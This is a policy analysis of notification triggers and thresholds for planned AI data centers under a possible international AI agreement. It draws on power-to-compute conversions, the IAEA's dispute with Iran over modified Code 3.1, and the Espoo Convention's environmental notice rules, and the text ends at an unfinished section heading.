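# Trigger thresholds for advance notice of planned AI data centers

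## What a notification trigger is, and how power, chips and computing speed convert

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses specialized chips for training AI models and running them for users. The largest draw as much electricity as a city; San Diego, for example, draws about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists the biggest as a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of computing equipment in November 2026. Amazon owns the chips there, and the AI company Anthropic uses them.

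An international agreement on AI could require each state to notify the others of a planned AI data center before it starts running. The notification trigger is the fact about a project that starts this duty, such as a signed agreement with a grid operator. No current treaty appears to impose such a duty for AI facilities. States have long had comparable duties for nuclear plants and for projects that may harm a neighbor's environment, and their experience with these is the closest evidence of how a rule for data centers might work.

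Advance notice would mainly allow more time for checking. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide checking into two tasks: confirming that declared uses of large numbers of chips follow the rules, and confirming that there are no hidden data centers. Their methods for the first task include monitoring devices that inspectors could attach to chips or to the cables between them. They expect that some of these devices could be added to chips already installed, so late notice would not rule out inspection. Early notice would still let both sides agree on where the equipment goes before construction starts.

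Notice would also let other states ask about things that satellite images don't show. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts recognize an AI data center in these images by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. The images often don't show who owns the chips, who uses them or how many buildings will stand on land that hasn't been cleared. Relying on images can also lead to errors that a single line in a notice would prevent. Epoch AI's analysts once mistook one type of cooling unit for another and put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size.

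The second task, finding hidden sites, is easier when analysts can compare images with a list of declared projects. Images alone leave large gaps. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database deliberately leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, which explains part of the shortfall. But sites under 100 MW are also hard to find, and together they could hold significant computing capacity.

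### The three parts of a rule

A notification rule must specify a quantity to measure, a threshold at which the duty to notify applies, and a moment when that duty begins. Suppose a treaty said that a state must give notice of any site with at least 100 MW of planned facility power within 30 days after the site's grid agreement is signed. Planned facility power is the quantity, 100 MW is the threshold, and the signature is the notification trigger. The lead time is the time between the notice and when the site starts operating.

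When notice is due can depend on whether the threshold counts planned or operating capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia where land clearing began in October 2023. The first building started up in June 2025 with an estimated 42 MW of computing equipment. The total reached 87 MW in May 2026 and 170 MW in August 2026. A 100 MW threshold that counted only operating equipment would have started the duty to notify in August 2026, almost three years after land clearing began and with two buildings already running. A threshold on planned capacity could have started the duty before any building stood.

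A builder usually buys or leases land first, then applies for permits and signs a contract for power. Ground-breaking follows, then the roof, the installation of chips, and energization, when the site first receives power for operation. The order varies, and large sites go through the later stages several times, building by building. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which limits how much notice any trigger tied to construction work can give.

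A notification rule can produce a miss, which is a relevant site that no state ever notifies, or a false alarm, which is a notified site that nobody ever builds. Triggering notification earlier in a project gives more time to act but includes more plans that will never be completed. Epoch AI lists a planned site in its database only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, so it sees most future capacity only two to three years ahead. Schedules can still change after construction starts. Microsoft, for example, paused construction of the second phase at the Wisconsin site in January 2025.

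A false alarm wastes some of the inspectors' time, and too many could cause them to overlook important notices. If the trigger misses a facility, other states remain unaware of something the agreement was meant to reveal. Negotiators concerned mainly about hidden computing would therefore accept a fair number of false alarms.

### From megawatts to chips to computing speed

The quantity can be electrical power, a number of chips or computing speed. Builders and utilities plan in megawatts, but other states mostly care about how much computing a site can do. Converting megawatts into computing speed takes three steps.

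The first step separates the power of the whole site from the power that reaches the computers. Facility power is the electricity the site can draw, and IT power is the part available to the computing equipment. The rest goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Engineers express the ratio as power usage effectiveness (PUE), normally the energy a facility consumes over some period divided by the energy its IT equipment consumes. Epoch AI uses a peak PUE instead, which compares the two capacities:

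IT power = facility power / peak PUE

Its default is 1.2 for hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. A threshold written only as "100 MW" would therefore be ambiguous by 20 to 40 percent. The rule would also have to specify capacity or consumption, since Epoch AI finds that large AI data centers typically draw an average of 60 to 80 percent of their capacity.

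The second step gives the number of chips:

chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead accounts for the processors, memory and other parts that share a server with the AI chips. IT overhead accounts for equipment outside the servers, such as network switches.

The third step turns chips into a common unit of computing. Chip makers state speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second, and the figure depends on how many bits represent each number. Epoch AI uses 8-bit operations, which to its knowledge most of the largest training runs use. It then divides by the speed of one H100, an older chip from the American company NVIDIA:

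H100-equivalents = total 8-bit FLOP/s / (1.979 × 10^15)

The divisor is half of the 3.958 × 10^15 on NVIDIA's data sheet. The published figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the rated speed by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation. Epoch AI believes that most large training runs don't use sparsity.

A site with 100 MW of facility power and a peak PUE of 1.4 has 100 / 1.4, or 71.4 MW, of IT power. The builder could fill it with GB300 chips, which NVIDIA sells in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives a chip power of 1,400 watts. Epoch AI puts server overhead at 1.53 and IT overhead at 1.14, based on the closely related GB200. Each chip accounts for 1,400 × 1.53 × 1.14, or about 2,440 watts, so the site has room for about 29,300 chips. NVIDIA rates a rack at 720 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, or 5 × 10^15 per chip after halving for sparsity. The site therefore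 reaches about 1.46 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 73,900 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, on the data center that Elon Musk's company SpaceX runs in Memphis, cites a company filing that describes a cluster of 110,000 GB300 chips with 220 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the servers. That is 2,000 watts per chip, close to the 2,142 calculated above, so a 100 MW site built the same way would hold about 7 percent more chips. Changing the PUE has a larger effect. At 1.2 instead of 1.4, the same 100 MW supports about 34,100 chips and 86,200 H100-equivalents.

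### How a fixed threshold drifts

The same site could instead be filled with H100s. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server adds substantially to that. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives a maximum of 10,200 watts for the DGX H200, an eight-chip server of the same generation. That is 1,275 watts per chip, or about 1,450 with IT overhead, so the site would hold about 49,100 H100s, which by definition are 49,100 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimates that a 400 MW data center holds just under 30,000 servers, which implies nearly 60,000 chips per 100 MW, so the H100 site may have somewhat more computing power than this calculation suggests.

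The newest chips widen the gap far more. NVIDIA lists 40,000 of its Rubin chips for a 100 MW site, with a combined 8-bit speed of 700 × 10^18 FLOP/s without sparsity, or about 354,000 H100-equivalents. The chip count assumes MaxLPS, a set of power-management techniques that includes letting busy racks use power reserved for idle ones. NVIDIA projects that these techniques fit up to 40 percent more Rubin chips into the same power budget. Without that gain, the site would hold about 28,600 chips. These figures rest on NVIDIA's specifications and projections, and a working site may fall short of them.

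| Chip | Chips in a 100 MW site | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents in the site | Facility power needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 49,100 | 1.0 | 49,100 | 204 MW |
| GB300 | 29,300 | 2.5 | 73,900 | 135 MW |
| Rubin, without MaxLPS | 28,600 | 8.8 | 253,000 | 40 MW |
| Rubin, with MaxLPS | 40,000 | 8.8 | 354,000 | 28 MW |

A builder who stays just under 100 MW can therefore install about five to seven times as much computing with Rubin chips as with H100s. Over the long run, efficiency has improved more slowly than in this latest jump. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that performance per watt rose 34 percent a year between 2019 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in hardware at roughly 40 percent a year. Epoch AI also finds that the largest site's power has doubled every 10 months and its computing capacity every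 7, which implies that computing per megawatt grew about 43 percent a year. At 40 percent, the computing that fits under a fixed power threshold doubles in about two years and grows more than fivefold in five. To keep that amount of computing constant, a treaty would have to cut a 100 MW threshold to 51 MW after two years and to 19 MW after five. At 19 MW, the threshold would start to cover many data centers that have little to do with AI.

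Some draft AI treaties set the threshold as a fixed number of chips, which does not account for improvements in performance per chip. A threshold of 30,000 chips would cover the H100 site in the table but not the GB300 site, which has 50% more computing power. The number of chips at a site can also change after the notice. NVIDIA advises operators to design a site for its eventual maximum and fill the rack positions over time, so an operator could add thousands of chips without any construction visible in satellite images.

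Power thresholds also affect countries differently. Epoch AI estimates that 170 MW of IT power at Horinger supports only 81,000 H100-equivalents, because Huawei's Ascend chips do less computing per watt. That is about 480 per megawatt, compared with roughly 1,180 at Colossus 2. China could fairly object that a common megawatt threshold would require it to give notice of sites with much less computing power than those the United States would have to report.

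A threshold in H100-equivalents would remove most of these distortions, but the builder may not have chosen its chips when it applies for permits or power, so the figure in an early notice would be a forecast. Other states would also find the figure hard to check from outside. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded a cut in the Horinger estimate from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. Power estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI reports that they fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so an outside estimate of 110 MW would be weak evidence that a state declaring 95 MW had understated its power.

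Even 8-bit speed becomes outdated as a measure, because chips improve in ways it does not count. According to SemiAnalysis, the GB300 has the same 8-bit speed as the GB200 but better memory and 4-bit performance. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The largest sites are also growing. In September 2024, according to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data center had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. By mid-2026 the record was about eleven times higher, and more than thirty sites had passed 100,000 or were due to by the end of the year. A threshold set at that level in 2024 would at first have applied to a single exceptional site, but within two years it would have applied to ordinary large ones. The growing number of notices is correct if the states are worried about a fixed amount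 of computing, but if they want to watch only the few largest sites, they have to raise the threshold as the record rises.

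## Nuclear facilities: the IAEA's design-information rule and the dispute with Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has asked states for advance notice of new nuclear facilities since the 1970s. Under a system called safeguards, its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons use uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes. To plan their checks, they need design information, which describes a facility's purpose, layout and capacity. States once had to supply it shortly before a facility received nuclear material. In 1992 the Agency moved the notification trigger earlier, to the decision to build. Iran accepted the earlier trigger in 2003 and rejected it in 2007, and Iran and the Agency still disagree about which trigger applies.

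The nuclear rule offers little evidence about thresholds, because it covers almost any reactor or enrichment plant. It is more useful for comparing triggers, because the same kinds of facility have been subject to both a late trigger and an early one.

### The rules and their two versions

Iran's duty to supply design information comes from its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, a treaty that took effect in May 1974. According to the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), Article 42 requires this information "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced into a new facility", a phrase that sets no date.

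The working details are in the Subsidiary Arrangements, a much more complex document required by Article 39 of the safeguards agreement. Acton explains in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (Carnegie Endowment, 2009) that parliaments ratify the agreement but do not have to ratify these arrangements. The state and the Agency usually change them by exchanging letters. Code 3.1 of the arrangements sets the deadline for reporting a new facility.

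Under the 1976 version of Code 3.1, a state normally had to report a facility at least 180 days before its first nuclear material was due to arrive. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved a new version in 1992. A state that accepts this "modified Code 3.1" must send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a facility or to authorize its construction, whichever comes first. It then sends fuller information as the project moves through definition, preliminary design, construction and commissioning.

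Acton says the rule changed because 180 days was too short for inspectors to plan and prepare safeguards. Inspectors can also learn things from an unfinished building that are hard to see later. The Legal Adviser argued that visits during construction help the Agency make sure nobody builds in a hidden route for diverting material. Under the 180-day rule, a state could also lawfully build most of a plant before telling anyone.

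The difference in lead time can be several years. Iran has long planned a power reactor at Darkhovin, in the west of the country. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report* dates the start of groundwork to 2022 and gives 2030 as Iran's estimate for completion. Under the 180-day version, notice could come about seven years after groundwork began, whereas the modified version would require it before any work on the site.

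Data centers take much less time to build than nuclear facilities, so earlier notice would add less lead time. Huawei's Horinger site took 20 months from land clearing to the first start-up, so notice 180 days before start-up would have arrived about 14 months into the work. Notice at the decision to build would have come at least 20 months before start-up instead of six.

States have widely accepted the early trigger, though slowly, because each had to agree to it separately. Iran agreed eleven years after the Board's decision. Acton reports that by 2009 every state without nuclear weapons that had significant nuclear activities had agreed. The IAEA Director General's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) says that Iran alone, among states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, does not apply the early trigger. This record is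 good evidence that governments can tolerate a duty to give notice so early, but weaker evidence that they give it on time, because the Agency can recognize a late notice only if it learns from another source when the project began.

### Iran's return to the 180-day version

Iran agreed to modified Code 3.1 in a letter of 26 February 2003, shortly after the discovery of a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment can produce reactor fuel or, if taken further, material for nuclear weapons. On 29 March 2007 Iran told the Agency it would return to the 180-day version.

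In 2007 Iran defended this step by arguing that its parliament, the Majlis, had not ratified the modification. Iran's mission to the IAEA later wrote in its *Communication Dated 5 March 2014 Received from the Permanent Mission* (2014) that Iran had "voluntarily implemented" the new version from 2003, then suspended it after the UN Security Council adopted what the mission called illegal resolutions against Iran's peaceful nuclear activities. On this account, Iran had made a voluntary concession in 2003 and was free to withdraw it.

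The Agency replied to Iran's letter the next day and has held the same position since. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) restates that Article 39 does not let one side alter the Subsidiary Arrangements alone, and that the agreement contains no mechanism for suspending them. Acton adds that the Majlis never ratified the original Subsidiary Arrangements either. Iran had also agreed to several later changes, such as stronger safeguards at Natanz as the plant grew, without asking the Majlis. The Agency has the stronger case on this point, because if ratification were necessary, the 180-day version would also have no force and Iran would have had nothing to return to.

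The disagreement soon affected two projects. Iran stopped sending the Agency updated design information for the IR-40, a research reactor it was building at Arak. From December 2007, it also refused to provide design information for a power plant at Darkhovin, although Iranian officials had publicly announced the decision to build it.

Iran also refused to let inspectors into the Arak site. The Agency checks design information by examining the documents a state has sent and then sending inspectors to compare them with the building. In a letter of 13 April 2007, Iran argued that its return to the 180-day version made such a visit unjustified while the reactor was at a preliminary stage of construction.

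### The Legal Adviser's conclusions in 2009

In March 2009 the Agency's Legal Adviser told the Board how to describe Iran's conduct in legal terms, distinguishing late information from refused access.

The adviser concluded that Iran's lateness in providing information about both Arak and Darkhovin was inconsistent with its obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements. But the adviser found it "difficult to conclude" that following the older version "in itself constitutes non-compliance with, or a breach of, the Safeguards Agreement". Article 42 is broadly phrased, and the adviser counted about 22 years before 1992 in which the Agency had accepted the older version as satisfying it. Many states also had no comparable duty yet. More than 60 had special protocols, meant for states with little nuclear material, that followed an older standard text. Another 27 parties to the Non-Proliferation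 Treaty (NPT) had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force.

The adviser was firmer that Iran's refusal to let inspectors visit Arak was inconsistent with the safeguards agreement itself. Code 3.1 governs when a state sends design information. Article 48 of the agreement separately gives the Agency a continuing right to verify the information it has received, regardless of how far construction has gone or whether nuclear material is present.

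Neither conclusion forced the Board to act. According to the adviser, "non-compliance" has no special definition in the Agency's Statute, its founding treaty, and triggers no compulsory action. The Board has to judge whether the Agency can still verify that no material has gone to weapons, and it must give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. If the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify this, it may report the matter to the Security Council.

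The adviser's reasoning shows why it is hard to decide where to put the details of an AI agreement. Fixed thresholds go out of date, so negotiators have good reason to place them in a technical annex that officials can update without a new round of ratification. Code 3.1 had that flexibility, but Iran's breach of it counted for less because the duty was in the Subsidiary Arrangements and the treaty above them was vague. Negotiators could reduce this risk by stating in the treaty that a breach of the annex is a breach of the treaty, and that no state may suspend the annex unilaterally.

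### From Fordow to the Isfahan plant

In September 2009 Iran told the Agency that it was building a second enrichment plant, now known as Fordow, near Qom. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the plant "perfectly legal". That could have been true under the 180-day version of the rule, provided the plant was not due to receive nuclear material within 180 days.

The United States claimed that Iran had started building before March 2007, while it still accepted the early trigger. If so, Acton argues, Iran had plainly breached its obligations. Acton thinks Iran was in breach even if it decided to build later, because it never had the right to abandon modified Code 3.1. On September 30 the Agency's Director General also concluded that Iran had violated its obligations. Acton treats late notice as non-compliance, which the Legal Adviser had not done six months earlier.

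In 2010, Security Council resolution 1929 separately obliged Iran to apply modified Code 3.1. Iran rejected that resolution too. It returned to the early trigger only under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, which limited its program in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and on 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1 again and ended its other nuclear commitments under the deal.

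In June 2023 the website of Iran's atomic energy organization indicated that it had chosen locations for new power reactors and a research reactor. That November the organization's head, Mohammad Eslami, announced that excavation for the main building at Darkhovin would begin "in the coming days". According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Darkhovin Nuclear Power Reactor Another Blemish on Iran’s Safeguards Compliance*, in February 2024 the Agency listed the start of construction there as a violation of modified Code 3.1. *Iran Failed to Declare New Nuclear Facility, IAEA Reports* (2024), from the Washington think tank FDD, gives the same account.

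The Agency has since added Darkhovin to its list of declared facilities, under the name Karun. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2026) describes it as in the early stages of construction. Of the facilities untouched by the June 2025 attacks, it was the only one inspectors had not visited since. The June 2026 report repeats the Agency's complaint that it received no early design information for any of the reactors Iran had announced.

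Iran's most recent notice of a new enrichment plant shows how little a notice can reveal. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant and agreed to the Agency's request for immediate access. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the visit never took place. Seventeen months later, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. A notice for a data center would therefore have to include the site's coordinates, and inspectors would need to examine the plans soon after receiving the notice.

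Iran has a reason to withhold a location, since the United States and Israel attacked its nuclear facilities in 2025 and again in 2026. In September 2026, Iran's ambassador, Najafi, argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allow a state to suspend an obligation when unforeseen events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. He pointed out that the Agency had itself withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. In November, Iran told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

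That argument is somewhat persuasive for visits to bombed sites. It does not explain why Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1 four years before the first attacks, and Najafi did not claim that it did. Sending documents is also much safer than hosting inspectors. In February 2026 the Agency offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at the atomic energy organization's headquarters in Tehran, but Iran had still not arranged this by November.

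States that fear attack could raise a similar objection to a register of AI data centers, because it would also serve as a list of targets. Large data centers are easier to find from space than a plant in a tunnel, so a notice would usually reveal less. The objection would be stronger for underground or otherwise hidden sites, which are also the ones other states would most want to know about.

The Board has called on Iran many times to apply modified Code 3.1, including in June 2024 (IAEA, 2025). It did so again in June 2026, in a resolution that passed by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). But late notice was at most a secondary complaint when the Board found Iran non-compliant and later reported it to the Security Council. The formal finding of non-compliance, in June 2025, concerned undeclared nuclear material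 and activities at undeclared locations. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to The Express Tribune (2026). That resolution referred to the 2025 finding and to the call for Iran to declare its enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it.

Even a formal finding took 15 months to reach the Security Council. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States argued that the Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance, and that the Board had repeatedly put off doing so. Their reading of the Statute conflicts with the Legal Adviser's view in 2009 that the term "non-compliance" does not require any particular action. An AI data center could open before a process this slow ended.

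### Proving when a state decided to build

The decision to build comes before almost everything else in a project, so it gives the longest lead time of any trigger that still requires a commitment. But it is hard for outsiders to date because, as Darkhovin shows, many different moments could be taken for the decision.

| Date | Event at Darkhovin |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Iran's atomic energy organization announces a plan for a 360 MW reactor |
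| By March 2009 | The IAEA's Legal Adviser cites officials' statements that the government has decided to build |
| 2012 | Engineers complete the design |
| December 2022 | Eslami launches "construction" on television |
| November 2023 | Eslami announces that excavation for the main building will begin within days |
| February 2024 | The IAEA reports the start of construction as a violation |

When the excavation began, Iran was more than fifteen years late if it had made its decision in 2007, but at most months late if it had decided in late 2023. *Iran marks start of work for Darkhovin plant* (World Nuclear News) reports the television launch and puts "construction" in quotation marks. A research reactor at Isfahan has a similar history. *The New Nuclear Research Reactor at Esfahan* (Bitaraf and Giveh, 2025) dates its announcement to April 2022, a small ceremony marking the start of construction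 to October 2022, and a more formal ceremony to February 2024.

In both cases the evidence came mainly from Iran's own announcements. The Legal Adviser relied on officials' public statements about Darkhovin, and the Agency later cited the atomic energy organization's website. Iran kept Fordow secret, and the date of its decision to build the facility was disputed. A decision trigger is therefore easiest to enforce against a state that announces its projects, but other states would usually learn about those projects anyway.

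Darkhovin also shows how an early trigger produces false alarms. Builders started two French-designed reactors there in 1979, but the project was canceled within months. A later plan for two more ended when China withdrew. The current reactor was still at a very early stage in July 2026, nineteen years after its announcement. The Agency can handle such false alarms because states build few reactors. A register of data centers would contain far more plans and would need a rule for removing abandoned ones.

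Syria is a harder case for any trigger because it gave no notice at all. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. In 2011 the Board found that Syria had breached the safeguards agreement itself, and was in non-compliance, by failing to declare the reactor and provide design information. This limits what can be drawn from the Legal Adviser's opinion on Iran, which concerned a state that offered to follow the older deadline.

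But the finding came almost four years after the building had been destroyed, and the early trigger had given the Agency no warning. Syria began to cooperate much later, and the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) credits it with concrete steps to help inspectors at several locations. When a government means to hide a facility, an earlier deadline mostly lengthens the period of breach. Other states still need intelligence or satellite images to find the site.

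Australia shows how early a willing state can give notice. In September 2021, Australia, Britain and the United States announced that Australia would acquire nuclear-powered submarines, and they informed the IAEA at the same time. The three governments then studied the options for 18 months and settled on a plan in March 2023, with the first submarine due in the early 2030s. Either date could count as the decision, but nobody had to settle which was correct because Australia gave notice at the earlier one. Australia's mission to the UN in Vienna has also pressed Iran to apply modified Code 3.1. The case supports an early trigger for governments that want others to know their plans, but it is weak evidence about other governments because Australia had already made its plan public.

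### When a company decides to build a data center

Modified Code 3.1 names two events, a decision to construct and a decision to authorize construction. The Iranian government makes both decisions for a reactor in Iran, but for most large data centers, a company decides to build and the host state authorizes it. The company's decision usually comes first, and the government may not hear of it for months. A treaty binds only states, so each state would need a domestic law requiring companies to report their decisions to the government before it could pass the notice on.

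The law would also have to define the company's decision by something that leaves a dated record. Several events could serve.

| Event | Who besides the company could confirm the date | Weakness as a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Directors approve the funding | Lenders and auditors | The company can approve one building at a time |
| The company signs a contract for power, construction or major equipment | The utility, contractor or supplier | Contracts may be confidential or conditional |
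| The host state grants a construction permit | The permitting authority | The permit may not reveal the computing capacity |
| Ground-breaking | Anyone with satellite images | Months of lead time have already passed |

Funding approval is the closest equivalent to a decision under Code 3.1. As the only trigger, it would repeat the problem at Fordow, because the company controls the record and could describe an early approval as provisional. A signed contract is better evidence, since another party holds a copy. Land purchases are less suitable because companies buy sites they may never use, and a purchase does not show how much computing capacity will be built there.

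A treaty could set the decision at the earliest of funding approval, a binding contract and a construction permit, and add that notice is overdue in every case once ground-breaking has begun. Other states would then not have to prove when the directors met. They could raise the question with a satellite image of earthworks at an unreported site, although they might still have to show that the site was a data center and that its planned capacity exceeded the threshold. The Agency reasoned in much the same way in its 2024 complaint about Darkhovin, inferring from the start of construction that a decision had already been made.

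Companies also change their plans, as Microsoft did in Wisconsin, and may approve a first building before they know whether they will want a fourth. The notice should therefore cover all the capacity a company has planned for the site, even if only part of it is funded. The company would report a cancellation or large change when it happens.

The staged reporting in modified Code 3.1 suits data centers. The first notice could give the location, the planned facility power and the owner. A second could give the type and number of chips once the company has ordered them, and a third could describe the finished layout before the power is switched on. Other states would get early warning without treating a forecast of computing capacity as a firm figure.

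The treaty would need to give inspectors a right to check design information from the first notice onward, in a provision separate from the deadline for sending it. Otherwise a state could use a dispute about when notice was due to keep inspectors out of the building, as Iran did at Arak. Visits to a data center matter most before the computing halls fill up, while inspectors can still compare the cabling and power supply with the plans.

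## Environmental notice to neighbouring states under the Espoo Convention

The Espoo Convention is a treaty on environmental impact assessment, the study of a project's likely effects that authorities consider before deciding whether to permit it. Governments adopted it in Espoo, Finland, in 1991 under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and it took effect in 1997. If a project in one country could do significant environmental harm in another, the host state must notify that neighbor while the project is still a proposal. Modified Code 3.1, by contrast, requires notice only once somebody has decided to build or authorize construction.

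Data centers do not appear on the convention's list of activities. A large gas plant that powers one can fall under the convention, but only if it is likely to harm a neighboring state's environment. Neither the United States nor China is a party. The convention is still useful as a model because it ties notice to a public event and its parties have had to deal with states that failed to give notice.

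### From the notice to the final decision

The official text, UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), requires notice of a project that meets two conditions. The project must be of a type listed in Appendix I, such as an oil refinery, large dam or motorway, and it must be likely to cause significant harm across a border. A refinery far from any border may therefore need no notice. A major change to an existing facility also counts as a project.

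The host state must notify its neighbors as early as possible, and no later than when it informs its own public. UNECE's *Guidance on notification according to the Espoo Convention* (2009) interprets the deadline as when the public learns of the national assessment process, so a company's press release would not set it by itself. UNECE recommends giving notice before scoping, the stage at which authorities decide what the assessment will study. Some countries have no such stage, and others hold it without the public, so notice can come at different points in a project. UNECE advises neighboring states to specify the timing in agreements with each other.

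The notice describes the project, what the host state knows about the project's effects abroad, and the kind of decision its authorities may take, and it sets a deadline for the reply. If the neighbouring state declines to take part or does not answer in time, the host state can continue with only its national procedure.

If the neighbor agrees to take part, the assessment must cover the effects on its territory, and its public must have an opportunity to comment equivalent to the one given to the host state's public. The two governments then consult. The host state must take the assessment, the comments and the consultations into account and send the neighbor its final decision with reasons, but the neighbor cannot veto the project.

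The convention does not set the length of the reply period. According to UNECE, a host state that allows three weeks at home might need to allow six or seven for a neighbor, because the documents and comments pass through two governments. In the cases UNECE collected, the neighboring public had 30 to 90 days to comment on the finished assessment, not counting extensions. An AI agreement that only required states to share information could use shorter periods, since nobody would have to study environmental effects or organize public hearings.

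### When a neighbor receives no notice

A state that believes a listed project will harm it, but has received no notice, can require the host state to exchange enough information to discuss whether significant harm is likely. If the two agree that it is, the normal procedure applies. If they disagree, either can take the question to an inquiry commission without the other's consent.

Each state appoints one expert to the commission, and the two experts choose a president. UNECE's executive secretary can make these appointments if a state refuses to cooperate. The commission has two months to give its opinion and can extend that by up to two more. Its opinion is advisory, but it prevents the host state from being the only judge of whether notice was due.

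The convention's Implementation Committee, made up of representatives of the parties, examines whether states have met their obligations. All the member states then decide at the Meeting of the Parties whether to endorse the committee's findings.

A state can ask to discuss whether an unlisted project is likely to cause significant harm across the border, and if both sides agree, they treat the project as though it were on the list. But the right to an inquiry commission covers only listed activities, so a host state can keep an unlisted data center outside the convention by disagreeing.

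### Data centers and the 300 MW heat threshold

The longer version of Appendix I that the parties adopted in 2004 does not mention data centers either. Its entry 2(a) covers thermal power stations and other combustion installations that produce at least 300 MW of heat, the same threshold as in the 1991 list. A gas plant built to supply a data center could meet this threshold, and some AI sites already run on their own turbines.

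The entry counts heat, whereas builders plan in electrical megawatts. If heat output means the energy released by burning the fuel, the conversion is:

electrical output = heat output × efficiency

Efficiency depends on the type of plant. A simple-cycle turbine lets its hot exhaust escape, while a combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to make steam and drive a second turbine. The table shows how much electricity different plants would generate from 300 MW of heat at typical efficiencies. The last two columns are calculated assuming that all the electricity goes to a data center with a peak PUE of 1.4 and GB300 chips, as in the earlier 100 MW example.

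| Gas plant | Typical efficiency | Electricity from 300 MW of heat | IT power supported | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbine | 35–40% | 105–120 MW | 75–86 MW | 78,000–89,000 |
| Gas engine | 42–48% | 126–144 MW | 90–103 MW | 93,000–106,000 |
| Combined-cycle plant | 55–60% | 165–180 MW | 118–129 MW | 122,000–133,000 |

The threshold therefore corresponds to roughly 105 to 180 MW of electricity. A data center with 150 MW of facility power would need at least 375 MW of heat with simple-cycle turbines, which is above the threshold, but at most about 273 MW with a combined-cycle plant, which is below it. Spare turbines would put a smaller data center above the threshold. A site that takes all its power from the grid might burn fuel only in its backup generators, however much computing it contained.

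Backup generators can be large enough to meet the Convention's threshold for combustion installations, which is 300 MW of heat output. At 40 percent efficiency, generators with a combined electrical output of 120 MW would release that much heat. Whether dozens of separate generators count as one "installation" depends on the aggregation rule.

European countries already assess data centers in this indirect way. *Power and place*, a guide to seven countries by the law firm Slaughter and May, finds that the capacity of the standby generators, rather than the data center's own demand, normally determines whether an environmental assessment is needed. Italy's threshold is 50 MW of standby capacity, with a full assessment above 150 MW, compared with 200 MW in Germany and 300 MW in the Netherlands. The guide warns that builders may choose countries with looser rules. A builder could presumably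 also replace some generators with batteries, which would lower the measured capacity without reducing the number of chips.

Governments can measure the computing equipment more directly, as EU law does. Slaughter and May also note that the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive has a reporting requirement for data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power. That threshold is far too low for an agreement about the largest AI sites, but the agreement could set a higher one using the same measure.

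The longer Appendix I also includes overhead power lines with a voltage of at least 220 kilovolts and a length of at least 15 kilometers, which a large grid-connected site may need. A neighbouring state notified of such a line might learn that a big customer was coming, but not what the customer would use the power for.

Even above these sizes, a plant or power line requires notice only if it is likely to cause significant harm across a border. Air pollution from turbines close to a neighboring country might qualify. Greenhouse gas emissions alone probably would not, because the convention excludes effects that are exclusively global. The convention covers environmental harm, so the dangers of the AI models inside the building would be irrelevant.

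### The Bystroe canal

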